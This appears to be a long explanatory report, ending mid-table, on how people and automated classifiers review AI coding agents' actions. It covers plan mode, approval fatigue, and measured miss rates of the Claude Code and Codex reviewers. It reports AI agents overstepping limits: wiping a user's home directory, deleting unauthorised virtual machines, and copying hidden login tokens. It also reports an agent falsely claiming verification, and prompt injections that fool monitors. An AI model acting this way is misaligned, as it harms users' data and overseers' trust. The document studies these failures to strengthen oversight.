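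Fable then started a critical review of its own design, which Guillemot hadn't requested. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the session moved first to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 correctly noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead a cleanup script to files elsewhere, so it wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`. To prove that the script wouldn't delete anything else, it ran it on Guillemot's home directory. The script deleted the home directory and left the junk in `/tmp` in place.

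Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, puts the loss at about 700 GB and also reports that the protection failed. 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) describes a different fault. The safety check reportedly passed and correctly identified the home directory as forbidden, but the cleanup step after the test reused the variable holding that directory's path and deleted the directory. This agrees with the variable collision Tom's Hardware reported, though Guillemot's own posts don't mention it.

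In both versions, the model passed the path of a critical directory to a working delete command. A failed test would normally produce an error message, but here it destroyed the files.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed. That is possible, but we can't tell from one incident whether Fable would have tested the script differently, and the test would have been reckless with any model.

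A safer test would use a disposable container without access to the real home directory. The agent could create a folder there with a few dummy files, link to it from the temporary folder, and check that the dummy files survive the cleanup. It could also replace the delete command with one that only prints the path it receives, which would have exposed both suspected faults. The container matters because using a pretend home directory on the real machine risks repeating GPT-5.6's mistake in July, when it confused a temporary `HOME` with the real one.

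Guillemot recovered part of his work. Many files were on GitHub, and copies of others remained in worktrees, session logs and `/tmp` itself. He used Codex to piece together the fragments. According to 凤凰网, he still lost a week's work.

### Rehearsals on a copy

Researchers have tried giving agents a copy of their environment in which to test a plan. In the simulated city of *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), agents handle a day's driving for a user. They rarely failed for lack of information, but they misjudged what their plans would do. The researchers therefore added a tool, SimAct, that leaves the prediction to the simulator. The agent proposes up to four plans, and SimAct plays each one to the end of the day in a copy of the city. It recommends

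p* = arg min G(ξ̂ᵢ), over the plans with C(ξ̂ᵢ) = 1

Here ξ̂ᵢ is the simulated outcome of plan i, G is its cost, and C equals 1 if the plan completes the day. SimAct picks the lowest-cost plan that completes the day, though the agent may choose another. The agent has to run the simulation before it starts and again whenever events depart from the plan, which limits how old a preview can get.

The copy contains only information available to the agent at the time, such as typical traffic and incidents it has already observed. The simulation leaves out later accidents, just as Anna's preview left out the 14:15 import.

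Many services can't be copied, so some systems have a language model simulate them. *Gecko* (2026) keeps a written record of the simulated system and instructs a model to update it after each tool call, so that a folder the agent creates is still there the next time it looks. In one mode, the model makes up the data for a read request and then treats it as fact to keep later answers consistent. The simulation can reveal that an agent has called tools in the wrong order or with the wrong arguments, but not how many of the shop's customers match a condition, because the simulated customers are invented.

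### How accurate are an agent's own predictions?

An agent can also predict the result of a command in its own reasoning before running it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) measured such predictions on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers compared each explicit prediction with what the computer returned and counted it as correct if the two had the same meaning. The model was right 69.9% of the time before training on environment responses and 78.3% afterwards.

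In one task, the trained model predicted that the mail server Postfix would reject unknown recipients before it reached the routing setting the model had planned to change, so the model changed the right setting instead. Before training, the model got the order of those steps wrong and ran out of time.

An agent whose predictions are right 78% of the time can avoid many wasted steps, but if its errors were independent, it would get ten predictions in a row right only about 9% of the time. The test covers only turns in which the model wrote down a prediction, and it has no separate results for destructive commands. An agent would rarely think to predict that a junction leads out of a folder, or that a colleague is about to import 8,400 customers.

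Predictions become less reliable when an agent uses them to choose among several actions. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent played the board game Diplomacy, in which all players move at once. It considered several moves, had a language model predict the board after each, and picked the one that looked best. With more moves to choose from, the predicted gain grew, but the actual gain did not. One explanation is that the move with the highest score is often the one the model overrates most. Similarly, an agent that compares five ways to free up disk space could choose the one whose danger it has missed.

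The predictions helped mainly when the other players' actions were known in advance, but an agent on a shared database usually lacks that information about its colleagues.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents in a simulated household and found that much of the value of imagining an outcome came from restating, at the moment of choice, what the agent already knew. Some of the benefit may therefore have little to do with foresight. Notes that recalled earlier events took less computation and gave part of the same benefit. The paper warns that an overly optimistic simulation may lead an agent to act when the necessary conditions don't hold, and it recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model first.

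A program can make some of those checks without predicting anything. *StateMirror* (2026) compares a coding agent's tool call with the workspace before the call runs, to find false assumptions about the files. It neither runs the call nor uses a language model. While building their test set, the researchers discarded 167 suspected mistakes because the reconstructed workspace showed that the agents' assumptions were true.

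## Plans and action descriptions written by the agent

A dry run previews one command. Before a longer job, an agent can also write a plan that describes in ordinary language what it intends to do and why, then wait for a person to approve it. A plan can include information that no tool computes, such as which part of the request the agent found unclear. But the reviewer is then relying on a description written by the same model whose mistakes they are trying to catch.

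### What plan mode enforces

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each have a plan mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before making them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's version:

1. The user switches to plan mode, for example by starting a request with `/plan`.
2. Claude reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project, and writes a plan.
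3. The user edits the plan, sends it back with comments, or approves it.
4. Approval ends plan mode and Claude starts work. When approving, the user chooses whether to check each edit personally or let auto mode's classifier review the agent's actions.

| Stage | What the harness enforces | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | It blocks file edits; the classifier or the user must approve shell commands that aren't on a read-only list | Finding the relevant facts and reporting them accurately |
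| Approval | It waits for the user's answer | Pointing out the risky steps |
| Execution | It applies the permission mode the user chose | Following the plan |

Approved shell commands run during the planning stage, so it isn't strictly read-only. If the classifier let through a test run like the one that wiped 1,206 records in the rebuilt Replit incident, the records would be gone before the user saw a plan. The block on edits also disappears if the user started the session with permission bypass available, even if it isn't active. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a stricter rule for the database company's coding agent, which can't modify files or run destructive commands while planning.

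Approving a plan changes which actions need a prompt, including actions that aren't in the plan. In auto mode, the classifier should still block actions that go beyond the request or look dangerous, but Claude can take an unplanned step that looks harmless.

### How plans and actions come apart

In the earlier Terraform example, where renaming a configuration block would have destroyed the shop's database, the agent's plan might have read "rename the block for consistency; no effect on running services". To notice the contradiction, a reviewer needs both the plan, which gives the reason for the change, and Terraform's preview, which shows its effect.

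An agent can also write a sound plan and then depart from it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, point out that nothing enforces the plan. The model chooses each step based on its current context, and the plan may lose influence as that context fills with error messages and file contents.

They analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. They scored compliance as

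PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned stages that appear in the run, and POC is the share that first appear in the planned order. PPF falls below 1 when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four stages, so PPC and POC are both 0.5. It has done no unplanned kinds of work, so PPF is 1, and the overall score is about 0.63.

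Compliance with the plan varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often left out stages or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and increased the number of bugs fixed. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so approving a bad plan without reading it can be worse than never asking for one.

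The plans in this experiment came from the researchers and named only broad stages. An agent might follow a detailed plan of its own more closely. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested this with 16 developers, who reviewed plans written by Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5) or Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol). Agents then carried out the approved plans without supervision. The developers had added 51 commitments that could be checked afterwards, and the agents kept 42 of them.

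One broken commitment was a final check of the result against every requirement, which the agent never performed. In another case, the agent planned to send all bookmark access through one new module to avoid changing 83 places in the code separately. It built the module, used it in one place, and changed the other places individually across 34 files. Every finished program passed the researchers' tests, so the tests alone would not have revealed these departures from the plans.

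### Two descriptions of one deletion

A useful description of a destructive action contains:

- **the exact targets**, as full paths, machine names or identifiers;
- **the number of items affected**, and their size if that matters;
- **whether the action is reversible**;
- **the way back**, including where the copies are and how long restoring them would take;
- **what happens on failure**, for example if a target is missing or the command stops halfway.

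Suppose the disk of the shop's staging server is full and Anna asks the agent to make room. A poor request for approval might read:

> I'll clean up old export files on staging to free disk space. This is safe because everything is backed up.

A good request for the same deletion might read:

> I plan to delete 41 files (18.3 GB) from `/srv/exports` on `staging-2`. They are the order exports for 2024, listed in `delete.txt`. The disk has no snapshots, so the deletion can't be undone from this disk. All 41 names and sizes match copies in the `shop-archive` bucket, but I haven't opened the copies. Restoring the files from the bucket would take about ten minutes. If any file is missing or has changed since I made the list, I will stop before deleting anything and ask you. If the deletion fails partway, I will stop and report which files are gone.

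The poor version may be true, but it would fit almost any deletion on that server, and Anna can't tell whether the agent checked that the backups exist or assumed it. The good version gives her something to check against what she knows. She might know, for instance, that the accountants still use the 2024 exports.

Waypoint, a system by Felder and colleagues, requires the agent to label each important assumption as something it found in the code, a claim from a named outside source, something it will test later, or an unsupported assertion. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the plan must include a test for it or explain what happens if it is false. The agent also has to list what it couldn't inspect. One developer the researchers interviewed had received a plan that couldn't be carried out because of a network restriction documented only deep in another team's wiki.

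A detailed description can still be false. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. The harness should therefore take the file list and count from a tool's output, and the model should supply only the explanation.

### The substituted virtual machines

In the case described earlier, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model failed to find those names in one namespace (a named group of resources) and ran its cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It stopped after the user objected. OpenAI says such cases remain rare in absolute terms.

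A check on the number of machines would have passed, because the user had approved three deletions and the model chose three machines. The model should have stopped when it could not find the names, since the machines might have been in another namespace or already deleted. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a review for such cases. If an agent about to carry out a plan finds an unresolved choice with serious consequences, it must ask the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. The review works only if the agent recognises that it faces a choice.

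A harness can enforce the limit without relying on the agent's judgement:

1. It looks up each name and finds the permanent identifier of the machine.
2. It saves the exact call, with its arguments and those identifiers, and shows them to the user.
3. After approval, it runs the saved call rather than a new one from the model.
4. If the arguments or the targets change, the approval lapses and the user has to decide again.

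In OpenAI's case, the first step would have failed, so there would have been nothing to approve. A call to delete machine 5 would have been a new request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a business system that works much like steps 2 and 3. It stores the tool, its parameters and the items they refer to, and resumes from that copy after approval. The agent can work on something else while it waits.

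The permanent identifiers matter because the same text can refer to different things at different times. If someone deletes `worker-1` and creates a new machine with that name while the request is waiting for approval, an approval tied only to the name would cover the wrong machine. For the same reason, an approval should expire soon and work only once.

Many agent frameworks don't yet tie approvals this closely to the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether eight approval mechanisms ran only what the person had approved. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK, one of the better ones, rejects a resumed run if its arguments have changed. Systems also differ in what they show the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems and found that most ask about single commands or calls, though some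 identify the request by the tool rather than the literal command. An approval for "the tool that deletes machines" would cover machine 5 as well as machine 1.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks the deletion of a database, machine or similar resource that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. This protection depends on the classifier comparing the names correctly, but it doesn't require the user to read another prompt.

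### How well people review plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest study of plan review, with 248 participants recruited online. An agent running GPT-3.5-turbo planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and half could check and correct each action as the agent worked. These halves overlapped to make four groups, including one that could do both and one that could do neither.

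One flawed plan, for two currency exchanges, put both into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it missed one of the exchanges. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, the result was never correct, yet 80% to 89% of participants trusted the plan to work. Letting participants edit the plan raised the share of correct results to only 10% to 13%.

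Editing also lowered the average quality of the three correct plans, from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Being able to edit did not help people judge which plans to trust, and it increased their mental effort and frustration.

The study probably exaggerates how often trust was misplaced. It counted anyone who trusted a flawed plan as mistaken, but the flawed credit card plan still led to a correct result more than 70% of the time without editing. The currency plan is better evidence because it always failed. The study also used an old model. Newer agents write better plans, though this could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

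Later studies tried to make reviewers more attentive, with mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the work, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

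The group that examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that answered no questions. In a model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without questions. The study therefore gives little reason to expect such questions to help.

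*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't noticeably more accurate. The extra confidence could be harmful if it leads people to approve riskier work.

Felder and colleagues first interviewed ten software developers. Six described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the code later. One had spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

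In the main experiment, each of the 16 developers used Waypoint to plan one feature for a bookmark manager and their agent's ordinary plan mode to plan another. Waypoint shows the plan as a document with marked assumptions, decisions and acceptance tests, and developers can comment on any part of it.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
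| Questions, requests and endorsements from developers | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Developers' commitments that the agent kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan by itself, although a short quiz found no significant difference in how well they understood the plan and the code. The experiment included no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people catch a dangerous plan. The higher share of kept commitments may also come from Waypoint's instructions to the agent, after approval, to check off each acceptance test and record its evidence. Six of the seven commitments broken in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps.

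### Whether one approval can cover the whole job

People who favour approving the plan point out that it catches misunderstandings before the agent has spent an hour on the wrong task and spares the user a long series of prompts. One of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for Felder and colleagues' *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The paper counts planning together with the agent as one of four kinds of oversight the developers had developed for themselves. It also reports that some of them assumed the agent would keep to the plan and reviewed its code less carefully.

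*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that somebody has to judge a flexible agent's actions while it works because nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take. A travel task from He and colleagues supports this. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent worked alone, 3% to 6% of the trips were correct, compared with 22% to 23% when participants could check each action. Approving the plan couldn't have caught the error, though most people who checked the actions missed it too.

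An approved plan can also state a goal without specifying how the agent will reach it. In another case from OpenAI, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. A remote job couldn't read its files, so the model searched hidden folders for stored login tokens and copied them to the remote machine. The user might well have approved a plan to "restore access and restart the job" without imagining that the model would do this.

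Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI combines the two kinds of approval. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an agent that browses the web and runs code. The user edits and accepts a plan, and the agent needs approval again if it wants to replace that plan. Separately, developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone:

- If an action is never irreversible, such as scrolling, it runs at once.
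- If it is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the user has to approve it.
- If it might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second model decides whether to ask.

Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Many valued the plan because they could add their own preferences. Several said the agent followed it faithfully, though three found it ignored some of their changes. They wanted separate approval for payments and emails, but half considered it unnecessary for putting a pizza in an online shopping basket. These are impressions from short sessions, and the study didn't measure how many bad actions people caught.

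Mozannar and colleagues also simulated the user with a language model that had extra information about each task, including a human-written solution plan. The system's accuracy on the test questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. This suggests that help from someone who knows the task is valuable. Unlike the simulated user, though, a real reviewer usually has no good plan to compare with the agent's.

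One approval is enough for steps that are easy to undo and stay inside a sandbox. In the renaming task, Anna can approve the plan once and let the agent edit and test in its own worktree with a private database. A deletion or a production migration needs separate approval when the agent is ready to run it, because the request can't contain the final targets until then. Separate approval isn't needed if the plan already lists the exact actions and the harness enforces it, as Terraform does with a saved plan file.

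Three Magentic-UI users who asked for a change to the plan found it excessive to have to approve the revised version as well. A harness could avoid this by treating the change the user requested as approved and asking again only if the agent had changed something else.

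## How well people and automated reviewers catch bad actions

Asking for separate approval before a deletion or a production migration only helps if the reviewer notices when the request is wrong. In tests by companies and researchers, human and automated reviewers caught anywhere from about 5% to 99% of bad actions. Much of that range comes from differences in what the tests counted as a bad action.

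### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. The company interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate and attributed it to approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all commands. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves about 99% of what it reviews. Measuring attention requires knowing how many of the approved commands the reviewer should have refused, which usage data don't include.

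Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command, because people send plans back to ask for changes. Anna might send back a safe plan because she prefers another library, but she is unlikely to have a preference about `npm test`. The 39% suggests that many users read plans closely enough to want something different, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

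### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts support the idea that attention slips. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

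Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its commands carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

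Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more freely. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

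Even a careful reader may learn little from an approval prompt. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

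Better prompts would help people who read them, but people who have stopped reading need fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget. It compares two hypothetical guards, one that prompts a developer five times and one that does so three hundred times. The second seems stricter, but by the three-hundredth prompt the developer may approve a malicious command without reading it.

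### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

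The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest of this table:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
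| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone, because people caught just 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both approvals would also bring back every prompt that the classifier was meant to remove.

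People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop fits approval fatigue, but there could be another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the share of dangerous commands that testers caught. The testers were not risking their own code and presumably wanted to finish a paid task, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

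The comparison with the classifier has a bigger gap, because Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also makes the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

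### A study in which people caught more

People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

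People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Anthropic's testers had a harder job because they had to pick out a single bad command from a long run of good ones. The people approving actions saw each one described in plain language, finished the whole session in about 11 minutes, and had good reason to refuse more than a third of the prompts.

The bad actions were also milder. One was calling the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved, quite possibly because they liked the idea. Only 35% approved permanently deleting the timesheet.

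A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had flagged. The reviewer flagged all seven bad actions and let eight harmless ones run without a prompt, which cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10. This group still blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions. So even if an automated reviewer flags every bad action, some can still go ahead when a person makes the final decision. Fewer prompts didn't improve people's judgement here, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

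A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. They then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they saw.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means something like deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how clearly the user had requested the action.

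Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but it doesn't give the risk of an ordinary session because Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. The manual group would contain about six seriously harmful sessions and the automatic group about seven, even though a lower percentage of the flagged automatic sessions were seriously harmful.

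The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Some manual-mode users also had broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends, so some of the harmful commands in manual mode may never have triggered an approval prompt.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order in which Claude Code checks each action in auto mode:

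1. It applies the user's own rules, which may forbid the action, allow it or require a prompt.
2. It allows actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the working directory.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

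The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage outputs only yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about that action before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The fast stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the slower stage reduced that to 0.4%.

The slower stage also let more bad actions through. In Anthropic's set of 52 real actions where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the fast stage missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, or about nine actions. Because the sample is so small, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the full system missed 5.7%.

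In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a user's request that Claude "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites history in the shared repository.

The current rules block production migrations by default, and a user's approval has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. If Anna tells the agent that it may run migrations, the block should stay in place. If she tells it to rename `surname` in the production database, the block should lift for that one action. She can also forbid an action during the conversation, for example by writing "don't push". But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the ban disappears if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

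### What each reviewer can and can't see

OpenAI's Auto-review does the same job for Codex, but only when the agent wants to go beyond its sandbox. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. This table draws on Anthropic's documentation and on OpenAI's *Auto-review*:

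| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, network requests and connected tools | Requests to go beyond the sandbox; connected tools that need approval |
| What it receives | The user's messages, the project's instructions and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results |
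| What it doesn't receive | The agent's messages and reasoning; the results of tool calls | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| What never reaches it | Read-only actions, most edits in the project, and commands that a narrow rule allows | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

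Anthropic leaves the agent's messages out of the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also leaves out tool results, because hostile text usually arrives through them, in a web page or a file. As a result, the classifier may lack facts it needs. If Claude cancels job `abc123`, the classifier has no way to check whether Claude found that ID in a list of Anna's jobs or made it up.

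Auto-review can look at the list and run its own read-only checks, though it rarely runs them. An instruction planted in a tool result can also reach Auto-review. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands in some cases.

When Auto-review refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome another way. The user can override some refusals, but not all. An override allows one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes through Auto-review again.

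### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how Auto-review works in practice with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review and got approval | 713 |
| Denied; the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied; the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. The share rises to 99.93% if actions that needed no review count as approved. Only three requests interrupted somebody, compared with all 720 under manual approval. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, which matches OpenAI's "roughly 200x".

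The snapshot shows how much convenience people gain, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a related test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. This measures only agreement with the staff, who may have approved requests without reading them, so it doesn't show how many approvals were mistakes either.

To measure safety, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases, because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The figures are for recall, the share of bad actions that the reviewer denies:

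| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that try to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections of every kind, including deletions and tampering with data | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% |

The drop from 99.3% to 90.2%, reported in a footnote, matters most to anyone worried about lost data. The average fell when deletions and tampering were added, so the added categories together must have scored below 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

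The MonitoringBench score uses a more generous rule. A run counts as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, even if the agent had already done some harm by then.

### The test with 128 ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst result for automated review. In April they gave Claude Code 128 routine requests to cancel jobs on a shared computing cluster, restart services, delete old files from cloud storage or remove old Git branches. Each request involved some targets that belonged to the task and others with very similar names that didn't.

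The requests varied in how clearly they named the target. One gave the full name of the job to cancel. Another mentioned only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The broadest request covered a range of tickets and left out the word "my".

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them touched targets that were off limits. Auto mode let 115 of those through, or 81%:

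| | Off-limits actions | Missed | Permitted actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions that the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The file edits exposed a gap in auto mode, which doesn't check edits inside the project because people can review them later through version control. In the test, the project folder also contained files that recorded the state of the jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting an object, it edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to avoid the classifier. A real project has the same gap if editing one of its files changes a live system, as may happen with cloud configuration.

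Even with the file edits left out, the classifier missed 70%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. Ji and colleagues don't consider the figures contradictory, because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions, and each had already struck a person as wrong, because an employee had refused it or someone had flagged it afterwards. The commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers were "clearly dangerous", and OpenAI's artificial cases include stealing secrets and uploading private data.

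Most of the off-limits actions in the 128 scenarios look ordinary. Deleting the branch `alice/cleanup-auth-4812-old` is routine if Alice requested it but a nuisance if Bob did. A reviewer can recognise every dangerous command and still miss such actions, because it also has to know who owns the branch and which branches Bob meant.

The classifier caught a larger share of bad actions when the request was broad, perhaps because a command that deletes ten things looks riskier than one that deletes one. Ji and colleagues warn that part of this pattern comes from the mix of tasks.

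### Rules that nobody had told the reviewer

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ran the same 128 tasks on newer software and found a more basic reason for the misses. The reviewers showed no statistically significant sign of being able to tell off-limits actions from permitted ones. The study tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and set Codex to send even changes inside the sandbox to its reviewer, which it normally wouldn't do. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the off-limits actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions.

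Of the 143 off-limits actions in this study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only files that belonged to the user, but the user's request didn't include that restriction. Reviewers who missed these actions had not been told the rule. A colleague who loses files is harmed either way, but the remedy is different when reviewers don't know the rule.

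Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete and in which environment. They had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed: original request | Missed: limits stated | Wrongly blocked: original request | Wrongly blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
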